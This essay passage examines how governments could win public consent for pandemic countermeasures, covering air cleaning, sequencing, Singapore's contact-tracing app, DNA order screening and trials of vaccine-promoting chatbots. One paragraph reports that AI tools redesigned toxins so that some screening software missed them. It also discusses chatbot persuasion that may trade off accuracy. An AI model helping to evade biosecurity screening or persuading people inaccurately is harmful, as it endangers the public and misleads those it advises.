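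Safety is the other uncertainty. Far-UVC produces some ozone, which irritates the lungs and can react with household chemicals to form fine particles. Short-term studies on skin and eyes have been reassuring, but no study has followed a large population living under these lamps for decades. A government that wanted to install them everywhere would have to tell people that the evidence so far is good and that long-term harm is unlikely but not impossible, much as the makers of a 100-day vaccine would.

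Vapors could be even harder to defend to the public. Patel and colleagues list glycols and low concentrations of hydrogen peroxide among the options for occupied rooms, and say these could be used in a crisis "without posing an immediate severe health threat." That level of safety may be acceptable in a lethal epidemic, but it would reassure few office workers.

### Sewage and nasal swabs

Most laboratory tests look for particular pathogens, so they can miss a new one. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads whatever genetic fragments a sample contains, and software flags an unfamiliar sequence that keeps turning up. Patel and colleagues propose sequencing waste from aircraft at ten major international airports, plus nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers a day. In their summary, they recommend 145 billion short reads (sequenced fragments) of wastewater and 16 million long reads from swabs each day, but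 their detailed calculations give about 90 billion and 515 million respectively, so the volumes are best treated as very rough. They estimate that each system would cost about $130 million a year.

Aircraft waste mixes material from hundreds of passengers, and sampling it requires nothing from them. Swabs contain the volunteer's DNA, so volunteers have to trust the laboratory to discard it. The team also suggests using leftover samples from clinics, which would avoid the need for volunteers, but patients might object if they learned about it from a newspaper.

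Officials need more public trust after the system raises an alarm. The system is meant to detect a pathogen that spreads without symptoms before it has infected 1% of Americans, or 3.4 million people. In the RAND scenario infections double every 1.6 days, so they would go from 1% to half of the population in about nine days. Officials would have those nine days to persuade people who feel well to stay at home. They might not know how dangerous the pathogen was, since they couldn't tell that from its genetic sequence alone. Setting the alarm to go off sooner would produce more false alarms, and each one would make people less likely to believe the next warning.

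*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2023) lists credibility among the defenses a country must have against such a "Stealth" pandemic, alongside sequencing, cures, protective equipment and healthy buildings. Credibility here means having experts who can assess the threat and whose advice people will follow.

### Contact-tracing apps and Singapore's broken promise

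A contact-tracing app can register an encounter only if both people run it. Their phones exchange temporary codes over Bluetooth, and if one person tests positive, the other can get a warning. If people mix at random and 80% of them use the app, it registers at most 64% of encounters (0.8 × 0.8). If 28% use it, it registers at most about 8%. About 28% of people in England and Wales used the official app in late 2020, and Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated that it still prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections in three months.

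Uptake was much higher in Singapore, where almost 80% of the 5.7 million people were using TraceTogether by January 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *Singapore’s COVID-19 contact tracing app can be used in criminal investigations* (2021). It helped that the government had announced that people would need the app or a token to enter many public places. The app's website also promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing.

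On January 4, 2021, a member of parliament asked whether police could use TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan answered for the government that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code lets them obtain any data for an investigation (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). Four days later, in a statement from the digital ministry, the government admitted it had been wrong not to say so earlier (MDDI, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021). The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) told parliament that police had requested the data only once, for a murder investigation. In February, parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape and drug trafficking (Bloomberg, *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes*, 2021).

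The episode was damaging because the government changed the terms after nearly everyone had joined, even though many people would probably be glad for police to use such data to catch a murderer. CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* notes that the police powers also covered the national check-in system and a tracing device for migrant workers. It is hard to say how much trust Singapore lost, because the app or token became compulsory at many venues that May, so later use doesn't show how many people were willing to take part.

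Apple and Google designed a system that reduces the problem by matching contacts on the phone itself, so there is no central record for police to demand. But it also means health officials learn less about where and how the disease is spreading.

### Checks on DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. The burden falls on researchers, who face some delays, and on companies, which bear costs that a less careful competitor avoids. A customer whom one company turns away can try another, so the checks work only if nearly every supplier in the world takes part.

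In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that some of the software used to screen DNA orders missed them. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the redesigns most likely to work. It still missed about 3%, which is a reason to have other defenses too, but screening is cheap and few people outside biology have reason to resent it.

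### Three strategies and what they assume about consent

The 2025 four-pillars plan, one of the strategies Scharfman and Strahle based their layers on, combines protective equipment, "biohardened" buildings, early detection and medical countermeasures. It relies on the fact that a pathogen has to enter the body to do harm, and that one that spreads widely leaves genetic traces. Protective equipment, biohardened buildings and sequencing should therefore work even against a pathogen nobody has imagined, and would keep essential services running until medical countermeasures arrive. The plan suggests stockpiling 30 million respirators in the United States for less than $500 million.

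It assumes that people will wear the equipment properly because they are terrified, at least when infection means almost certain death. The anthrax attacks offer some support, since postal workers were more likely to finish their antibiotics where colleagues had died. But many still stopped early, and wearing a respirator through every shift for months is arguably harder than taking pills. Fear can also keep people from coming to work at all. GCSP expects this in a "Wildfire" pandemic, in which justified fear of a lethal, fast-spreading disease causes essential services to break down. Workers also seem less likely to trust the equipment if it is first issued during the emergency.

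Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worries instead that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) and its sequel, *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up defensive technologies that don't give those authorities more power, an approach he calls defensive (or decentralized, or democratic) acceleration. He blames coercive distancing rules and vaccine mandates for a political backlash that may last decades, and he faults WHO for taking years to acknowledge that COVID-19 is airborne.

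Buterin illustrates the idea with a story about a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air heavily, and pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60% of people voluntarily put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out in two months. The story is not a model, but a rough check is possible. If the 60% who comply infected nobody and everyone else behaved as usual, transmission would fall by 60%. That would stop an outbreak only if filtering had already brought R below 2.5. In practice, some people would infect others before their tester beeped, so the filters would have to lower R further.

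The strategy assumes that consent is easier to get when people keep control of their own devices and data. That seems right, and Singapore's experience supports it, but the strategy replaces trust in officials with trust in software and cryptography, which most people can't check either. It also requires someone to have installed filters throughout the buildings before 2042. Buterin would consider some central control if the risk from AI became severe enough, in the form of industrial AI chips that stop running unless international bodies approve them every week.

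Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He considers inventions that would destroy civilization by default, such as a technology that lets a semi-skilled team of five, working for a year, release a biological agent that kills billions. In a large enough population, a few people will want to do this. The threat of punishment won't deter them all, and no one can count on persuading the rest. If the materials are also easy to get, Bostrom argues, the remaining way to stop them is "preventive policing", which means watching everyone closely enough to intervene before an attack.

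Bostrom's most extreme illustration is a "freedom tag" that everybody wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones feed software that looks for suspicious activity and alerts an officer. Bostrom does not recommend building it. He acknowledges that such a system could entrench a despotic government, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a critique, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, but a few would be enough for Bostrom's argument to hold. A better reply is that AI has not yet made a catastrophic biological attack easy for a small semi-skilled team, as his argument requires, and checks on DNA and other supplies may keep it hard.

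Governments would need public consent for Bostrom's surveillance system before the danger was visible, when by his own account they are least likely to get it. He expects wide support for intense surveillance after some spectacular disasters, and he concedes that without such evidence the will to act may never appear. But he also thinks the system would take years to build and might have to work within days of a discovery. He suggests, among other options, building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. Citizens would then have to believe a promise about how the state will use its powers later, and Singapore's much smaller promise lasted less than a year.

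### Does passive defense avoid the trust problem?

Passive defenses work whether or not people cooperate. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* argues that widespread far-UVC lighting might end an outbreak before anybody noticed it. Its author, who once worked on far-UVC and admits to a probable bias, would shift resources only slightly toward such measures.

Passive equipment has an advantage over masks because people don't have to decide whether to use it. Masks put nothing in the body and collect no data, yet they became a political symbol in the United States within months. Officials first told the public not to buy masks, partly to save them for hospitals, then reversed themselves in April 2020. President Trump announced the new advice but said he didn't plan to follow it. That June, 76% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that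 they wore a mask in stores all or most of the time. By August, when many stores and states required masks, the figures were 92% and 76%.

The political fight over masks continued after mask mandates ended. Several states banned local mask requirements in 2021. In August 2024, Nassau County in New York made it a crime to hide one's face in public, with exceptions for health and religion. Part of the trouble is that wearing a mask, or refusing to, visibly shows which side a person is on, while being in a room with a ceiling air filter does not.

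But people can also reject things that require no effort from them. Utah and Florida, for example, banned adding fluoride to drinking water in 2025. Opponents doubted its safety, and many also disliked having no practical way to avoid it. In the spring of 2020, rumors that 5G signals spread or worsened COVID-19 led people in Britain to set fire to dozens of phone masts. Far-UVC lamps and glycol vapor would be open to similar suspicions, because they add radiation or a chemical to a room and occupants can't easily avoid it. Filters only take things out, so they are probably the safest choice politically, even where lamps would clean the air better.

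Money may be a bigger obstacle to cleaner indoor air than public distrust. A landlord who installs filters pays for protection that mostly benefits tenants and the people they would have infected. During the pandemic, US schools could spend federal relief money on ventilation, and few people campaigned against cleaner air. Even so, only 28% of public schools in a CDC survey in early 2022 were using high-efficiency (HEPA) filters in classrooms.

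Federal biodefense has a similar gap. Jacob Swett and Aman Patel explain in rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* that most of the money goes to drugs and vaccines, and that the law ties one large fund, Project BioShield, to an official list of threats. The government's program for advanced research and development has no place for filtration, far-UVC or better respirators. Swett and Patel work for Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that promotes such technologies, so they have an interest in making this case, but the law does restrict the fund as they describe.

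Equipment stockpiles also need support from successive governments. Respirator filters usually last two to five years in storage and facepieces five to ten, so a stockpile needs repeated funding even when there is no emergency. The slower of the two respirator purchases would cost $400 million, less than the mRNA projects that the United States cancelled in 2025. A future administration could cancel the respirators just as easily, particularly if its voters still associated face coverings with lockdowns.

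### Buying time for voluntary vaccination

Defenders of physical measures can reply that they don't need to replace vaccines, only to hold off the disease while people make up their minds. In the fast RAND scenario, infections double every 3.43 days even under strict controls. Starting from a single case, half of the vital workforce is infected by day 79. The vaccine reaches everyone on day 130, and that assumes the 100 Days Mission succeeds. Reaching half of 16 million workers takes about 23 doublings, so spreading those over 130 days would require a doubling time of 5.7 days. Respirators and filters could therefore fall well short of stopping the outbreak and still keep more than half of these workers free of infection until the vaccine came. (The 50% target is arbitrary, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. In a scenario where every infection is fatal, it would also mean a terrible number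 of deaths.)

Cleaner air would also reduce the number of people who have to accept the vaccine. Adding 2.5 air changes an hour to a room that has one cuts the concentration of virus by about 71%, because the air clears 3.5 times as fast. If half of all infections happen in rooms like this and fall in proportion, an R of 3 drops to about 1.9. By the coverage formula, the share of people who must take a vaccine with 90% efficacy then drops from 74% to about 53%. The assumption about where infections happen is only a guess, but if it holds, a country could tolerate far more refusal and would have less reason to consider a mandate.

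Unlike advertising, a slower epidemic also gives cautious people time to see how a new vaccine affects others, and gives safety agencies time to look for rare harms, before the epidemic is at its worst.

In the RAND scenarios, however, everyone outside the vital workforce avoids all in-person contact outside their household until the vaccine arrives. A plan built around equipment that needs little public trust therefore also depends on more than 300 million people staying at home for over four months, which is a far greater imposition than an injection. This is the best argument for putting filters in schools and shops as well as power plants, since cleaner air there might allow shorter or milder closures in a less extreme outbreak.

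Physical defenses can't fully replace medicine. Cleaning the air does little against a disease that spreads by touch, food or mosquitoes, and it helps less when two people talk face to face than when they share a large room. Physical barriers also don't give people immunity, so unless the pathogen has disappeared, the outbreak can return once people stop using them. A pathogen that spreads silently for months may infect millions before any sequencer detects it. Filters and respirators could still protect the uninfected, but those already infected would need a drug and would have to be willing to take it.

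## What makes people more willing to accept a countermeasure?

Making a vaccine easier to get raises uptake more reliably than arguing for it. Reminders and information have smaller effects, and a recommendation from a familiar doctor or local leader probably helps. Talking to an AI chatbot makes parents say they are more willing to vaccinate their children, but reading an ordinary leaflet does the same. There is very little evidence on whether commitments made before an emergency, such as published rules for stopping a rollout, would make people more willing to accept a new vaccine.

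### Trials that counted vaccinations

The most useful trials count vaccinations instead of asking people what they intend to do. *Recipient-focused interventions to increase vaccine uptake in high and upper-middle income countries* (Davies, Davies and colleagues, 2025) combines 223 randomized trials of this kind and reports the results as odds ratios. The odds are the number of vaccinated people divided by the number of unvaccinated, so an odds ratio of 2 would mean a rise from 50% vaccinated (odds of 1 to 1) to 67% (2 to 1). The third column below converts each odds ratio this way.

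| Intervention | Odds ratio (range) | Uptake, if it would otherwise be 50% | Trials from 2020 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds combined | 2.09 (1.66–2.63) | 68% | Weaker (1.45) |
| Covering costs or paying a reward | 1.87 (1.47–2.40) | 65% | Weaker (1.35), possibly no effect |
| Easier access | 1.74 (1.35–2.26) | 64% | Similar |
| Education and reminders | 1.47 (1.29–1.67) | 60% | Similar |
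| Reminders | 1.36 (1.22–1.50) | 58% | Similar |
| Education | 1.33 (1.19–1.49) | 57% | Similar |

Easier access means offering vaccination in more places, at more convenient times, or to people who have come to a clinic for something else. The case for it is the strongest of the six, despite its slightly lower average, because its effect held up after 2020. The effect also held up outside the United States when the same team separated the components of each program in Davies, Davies and colleagues (2026), *Effectiveness of interventions to increase vaccine uptake*. In their example, a typical education program raises uptake from 20% to 25%, and adding opportunities to get vaccinated raises it to 33%.

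Most of these trials involved familiar vaccines, such as those against influenza and HPV, and none took place in a low-income country. The results may not fully apply to a vaccine developed in 100 days, which would give people more reason to hesitate.

*Last-mile delivery increases vaccine uptake in Sierra Leone* reports on a trial in 150 remote communities, under conditions closer to an emergency. The trial sent COVID-19 vaccine and health workers to villages and organized local support for vaccination. Uptake rose by about 26 percentage points within two or three days, at $33 per person vaccinated. The design can't separate the effect of delivery from that of the local organizing. But villagers' trust in their government is unlikely to have changed much in three days, which suggests that many were already willing to be vaccinated.

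Making a countermeasure easier to get does little for people who already have easy access. Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested text reminders on more than three million US pharmacy customers who were due for a COVID-19 booster. The reminders raised uptake within 30 days by about one percentage point, and offering a free ride to the pharmacy did not increase it further.

*Mobile Phone Text Message Reminders to Improve Vaccination Uptake* pools 25 studies and finds that text reminders made people 9% more likely to get vaccinated, which would raise uptake from 50% to about 55%. Texts are cheap enough to be worth sending even for a gain this small. They presumably work mostly on people who meant to get vaccinated but forgot.

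Payments raised uptake in trials before 2020, but Davies and colleagues found no clear effect after that. Members of the public who advised the team feared payments would cause distrust in the long run. Florian Schneider and colleagues looked for such damage after a Swedish payment experiment and US state incentive programs, and reported in 2023 that they found none.

### Doctors, neighbors and politicians

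People who trust their doctor are more likely to follow medical advice, as the anthrax attacks showed, but that does not prove the doctor's words changed their minds. Noel Brewer and colleagues tested the effect of what doctors say in 29 North Carolina clinics. They trained some doctors to announce briefly that a child was due for HPV vaccination, in a way that assumed the parents would agree. Six months later, coverage among 11- and 12-year-olds had risen about 5 percentage points more than in clinics without training. Training doctors to hold open-ended conversations made no detectable difference.

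Longer conversations may work better with adults. In *motivational interviewing*, a counselor asks what the person thinks and helps them work through their own reasons for and against. Davies and colleagues estimate that including it multiplies the odds of vaccination by 1.57, with a wide range (1.10 to 2.26).

Telling people what doctors in general think can also help. In the Czech Republic, most people believed that only about half of doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, when about 90% did. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues told a randomly chosen group the true figure, and vaccination in that group rose by about 4 percentage points over the following nine months. This is a good result for such a simple message, but it depends on doctors actually trusting the vaccine. With a vaccine developed in 100 days, many doctors might want to see more data first.

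A campaign that relies on family doctors also misses the about 16% of US adults who, according to KFF, don't have a doctor they trust. Of these adults, 46% think it is probably or definitely true that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of adults with a trusted provider.

Community health workers and local leaders might reach some of them. Davies and colleagues found that programs delivered by community members together with health professionals had about 1.5 times as large an effect on the odds as programs delivered by professionals alone. The estimate for adolescents is 6.4, but only two groups in all the trials tested it. *Community Engagement in Vaccination Promotion* reports average gains of 24 to 45 percentage points for different kinds of community program. Results varied enormously between studies, so these averages are poor predictions for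 any particular place.

Politicians can be local messengers too. In 2021, Bradley Larsen and colleagues showed people in about 1,000 randomly chosen US counties YouTube advertisements in which Donald Trump recommended the COVID-19 vaccine. They estimate that the advertisements led to roughly 104,000 additional vaccinations at less than $1 each, though the statistical evidence for this is weak.

### Telling people about a vaccine's drawbacks

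Experiments on how to describe a vaccine mostly measure attitudes, so they are weaker evidence about uptake than the trials above. In the most important one for a fast rollout, *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes either vague, reassuring information about a vaccine or plain information about its good or bad features. Plain negative information could make people less willing to take the vaccine, but it increased trust in the health authorities. The vague information did not increase acceptance either, and it reduced trust and made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

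Candor had a smaller benefit in a British trial from April 2021. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers rewrote persuasive messages about COVID-19 vaccines as balanced accounts of benefits, risks and uncertainties. Readers overall found the new versions no less trustworthy, and people with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found them slightly more trustworthy.

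In an emergency, being candid about a countermeasure's drawbacks could lead to many more deaths in the short term. Suppose officials offer a vaccine to 10 million people, and disclosing a drawback lowers uptake by 5 percentage points, so 500,000 fewer people take it. If 30% of those 500,000 catch a disease that kills 0.5% of those infected, and the vaccine would have prevented 90% of the deaths, about 675 more people die. If the disease kills 10% of those infected, about 13,500 more die.

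Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* argues that openness is worth such a drawback because it protects the trust needed for later doses and the next crisis. That is plausible, but the experiments measured trust soon after people read a message, and nobody has shown that the trust lasts or leads to more vaccinations years later.

The better argument for candor is that concealment seldom works for long. Doctors and journalists found the clots and the myocarditis of 2021 within months of the first injections. An agency that had kept quiet would have lost the same people a little later, along with others who felt deceived. Officials who disclose a vaccine's risks can also lose fewer people by presenting them next to the risks of the disease. In the deadlier epidemic, that comparison would strongly favor vaccination for almost everyone.

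### Conversations with AI

Chatbots have so far not been more persuasive than a good leaflet, even though they can answer each person's worries at any hour, which no health agency has enough staff to do. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and Britain to government leaflets, a conversation of at least three minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, or nothing. The leaflets raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, the chatbot in its usual style by 0.48, and a chattier version by 0.33. After 45 days, only the leaflets still had a measurable effect, and it was small. No group reported more vaccinations, although 45 days may be too short to get an appointment.

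A larger American trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, recruited 7,368 people in October 2025. On a scale from 0 to 100, a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo raised intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points and a daughter by 7.7. A CDC brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5, and the differences between chatbot and brochure could easily be due to chance. Only 0.4% of the chatbot's claims were medically inaccurate, although another AI model checked them. Both trials used models well behind today's best, so newer ones might do better.

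Two trials in China found that chatbots can change behavior.

| | Mainland China | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,671 parents of girls in middle school | 374 people aged 65 and over |
| Vaccine | HPV, mostly paid for by parents | Pneumococcal, free |
| Compared with | Usual care | Standard videos, sent by chatbot |
| Result with the chatbot | 7.1% vaccinated or booked | 29.4% vaccinated |
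| Result without it | 1.8% vaccinated or booked | 18.7% vaccinated |

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the mainland trial, in which most of the successes were vaccination bookings. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group had received a dose by the end of the two weeks, compared with one in the other group. The chatbot apparently helped willing parents to act. It did not significantly change parents' willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine, but 49% of its users consulted a health professional about HPV vaccination, compared with 18% of other parents.

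*A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Hong Kong system, which relied largely on prepared material. It sent people different videos depending on how ready they were to get vaccinated, answered questions from a database, and told those who were ready where to find a free vaccine nearby. This is the strongest evidence that a chatbot can raise uptake, because everyone counted as vaccinated supplied a receipt.

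AI can also help people argue with vaccine skeptics online. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (Li, Bae and colleagues, 2026), 550 social media users replied to two skeptical posts, some with AI help and some without. On a seven-point scale, those with help rated their replies as more effective (about 6.1, against 5.7) but less authentic in tone (about 5.8, against 6.3), and they were no more willing to post them. Participants rated their own replies, so these results are weak evidence that the replies would persuade a skeptic.

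Outside trials, people who ask AI about their health are more likely to believe false claims about vaccines. In KFF's May 2026 survey of 2,480 US adults, 35% of those who used AI for health advice at least weekly said it was probably or definitely true that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never did. For health advice from social media, the figures were 37% and 16%. The link remained after KFF adjusted for age, race, education and party.

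This correlation doesn't show that chatbots spread the claims. People who doubt their doctors may turn to a chatbot for a second opinion, and many of the same people may use social media heavily. The low error rate in the American trial also makes it less likely that chatbots are the main source of the claims. However, researchers had instructed the chatbot in that trial to promote vaccination, and one that follows a skeptical user's lead might answer differently.

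### Would people accept persuasion by AI?

A chatbot that changes minds could still damage trust if people thought its use was illegitimate. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, the chatbot was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating and instructed to encourage vaccination. The parents had agreed to take part in research. If a government did the same to citizens who thought they were using a neutral information service, many would reasonably call it manipulation, even if every statement was true.

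Making a chatbot more persuasive may also make it less accurate. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and reported in 2025 that the methods that made models more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate. A health agency that judged its chatbot by how many people it persuaded could likewise end up with a less accurate one.

These concerns are weaker for a chatbot that answers questions, discloses who runs it and what its instructions are, and refers people to a doctor. It should also be able to tell someone that a vaccine is unsuitable for them. The issue is becoming practical because researchers are adapting the mainland Chinese chatbot for pandemic preparedness, according to LSHTM, the London public health school. After an attack involving AI, a chatbot built on the model of a company that people blamed would be a particularly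 poor choice. None of the trials examined whether the public would accept any of these chatbots from a government.

### Planning for distrust

*A practical agenda for incorporating trust into pandemic preparedness and response* (Bollyky and Petersen, *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, 2024) argues that governments should try to build trust but also plan for distrust, as they would for a shortage of hospital beds, in case that effort fails.

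The first part of their agenda is to keep existing trust. Governments should compensate people for the costs of restrictions, lift restrictions as soon as they can, and explain how they expect the emergency to end. They should give clear instructions while admitting that the advice may change. They should avoid condemning people who refuse, since they may have a medical condition or bad experiences with the health service, and insults make them harder to persuade.

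Where trust is already low, Bollyky and Petersen recommend less coercion and more practical help, such as paid sick leave, delivered with local doctors, churches and community leaders. They cite Liberia's 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which transmission began to fall after youth leaders, pastors and imams joined the search for infected people. The leaders' involvement may have contributed to the decline, but other parts of the response were expanding at the same time.

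Governments should measure trust continuously, down to the local level, using surveys, social media and fieldwork. Petersen led a project that did this in Denmark during COVID-19. The main difficulty is that people who distrust the government are more likely to refuse its surveys, so the measurements may be least accurate where trust is low, which is where officials most need them.

The agenda is sensible, but the evidence for it is uneven. Experimental evidence supports candor and the use of some local messengers, while the evidence for monitoring comes mainly from one high-trust country's experience. Bollyky and Petersen themselves warn that candor may work less well in polarized societies, where opponents can exploit any admission of uncertainty.

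### Promises made in advance

During an emergency, people may suspect that officials are choosing rules to suit a decision they have already made. Publishing the rules beforehand would make that suspicion harder to sustain.

A government could publish thresholds for starting and stopping a rollout. It can't set the numbers before it knows the pathogen, but it could commit to a method, such as suspending a vaccine for any age group in which the vaccine is expected to cause more severe harm than it prevents. For AstraZeneca's vaccine in 2021, that rule would have excluded people in their twenties when infections were low and included them when infections were high. The closest real example is the FDA's tougher standard for COVID-19 vaccines, published in October 2020. Willingness to be vaccinated rose that autumn, but Pfizer's excellent results also came out then, so the rise is poor evidence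 that the standard helped. A threshold can backfire if officials change it. In February 2021, German leaders made further reopening depend on a threshold of 35 weekly cases per 100,000 people instead of the familiar 50, and critics accused them of moving the goalposts.

There is slightly better evidence that people care whether safety decisions are independent of politics. In a 2020 survey experiment by Scott Bokemper and colleagues, Americans were less willing to take a vaccine approved a week before the presidential election than one approved a week after it. The experiment measured only intentions, and it tested the timing of approval, not the design of a safety board. The case for a board with fixed terms, its own access to data and published votes therefore rests mostly on reasoning, not direct evidence. Kennedy's dismissal of the whole vaccine advisory committee does show why members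 would need legal protection from removal.

Emergency powers often have expiry dates, but the effect of these dates on public consent is unknown. Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years and required a House of Commons vote every six months. MPs renewed it by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March. But the government imposed most of its lockdown rules under a 1984 public health law, which those votes did not cover. An expiry date reassures people only if it applies to the powers they object to and lawmakers are willing to let those powers lapse.

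Governments could also ask members of the public, before an emergency, how much risk they would accept. A group chosen by lot could spend several days discussing questions with experts, such as whether to offer a vaccine without an efficacy trial if the disease kills one in ten, and what rate of severe injury should halt vaccination. In 2005, the CDC supported discussions with a few hundred citizens about who should get scarce vaccine in an influenza pandemic. The participants ranked keeping society running above reducing individual deaths, and later federal guidance moved in that direction. This is evidence that deliberation can inform policy, but it doesn't show that people who did not take part would find the policy more acceptable.

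In *Strategies for Building Confidence in the COVID-19 Vaccines*, Brunson, Buttenheim and colleagues (2021) recommend local public oversight committees for similar reasons. They argue that people will have more confidence in a vaccination program they help to govern, but they offer little direct evidence that such committees raise uptake. All four commitments are cheap compared with a stockpile, so weak evidence may justify trying them. Researchers could now test how the commitments affect people's intentions to accept a countermeasure, using the same kind of survey experiment that tested emergency authorization.

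### Can trust be built in time?

The main objection to all this is that trust comes from decades of fair and competent government and no message can replace it. Bollyky and Petersen quote Bill Gates's view that building it "takes years of painstaking, purposeful work," and they largely agree. The evidence above is largely consistent with this view, since messages usually have small effects that fade.

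But a government can get more people vaccinated without repairing trust in general. The Sierra Leone trial raised vaccination by bringing doses to villages, and the mainland Chinese chatbot raised it without measurably changing confidence in the vaccine. These methods mainly reach people who are willing or undecided. They help much less in a country where every pharmacy already has doses and a third of adults firmly refuse. In such a country the objection is mostly right, and a government that waits for the emergency will have few good options.

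A different criticism is that trust is the wrong aim. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that institutions should aim to be trustworthy and to give people good evidence of it. By that standard, a method that raises acceptance of good and bad vaccines equally is dangerous, even if it does well in trials. A confident announcement by a doctor, a cash payment and a persuasive chatbot could all have this fault. Published data, stopping rules and independent boards are better in this respect, because they should lower acceptance when a vaccine turns out to be harmful.

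O'Neill's view seems right as a guide for officials, but deserving trust doesn't guarantee getting it. Engebretsen and Baker (2023), in *Health Preparedness and Narrative Rationality*, point out that many frontline health workers in England, mostly from ethnic minorities, declined COVID-19 vaccination in early 2021 although they had the same training and information as their white colleagues. They attribute this to a long history of discrimination and want health authorities to listen to the reasons behind such refusals before trying to correct them. An honest agency with a good vaccine would still have to listen first, and starting before an outbreak would be much easier than starting in its first weeks.
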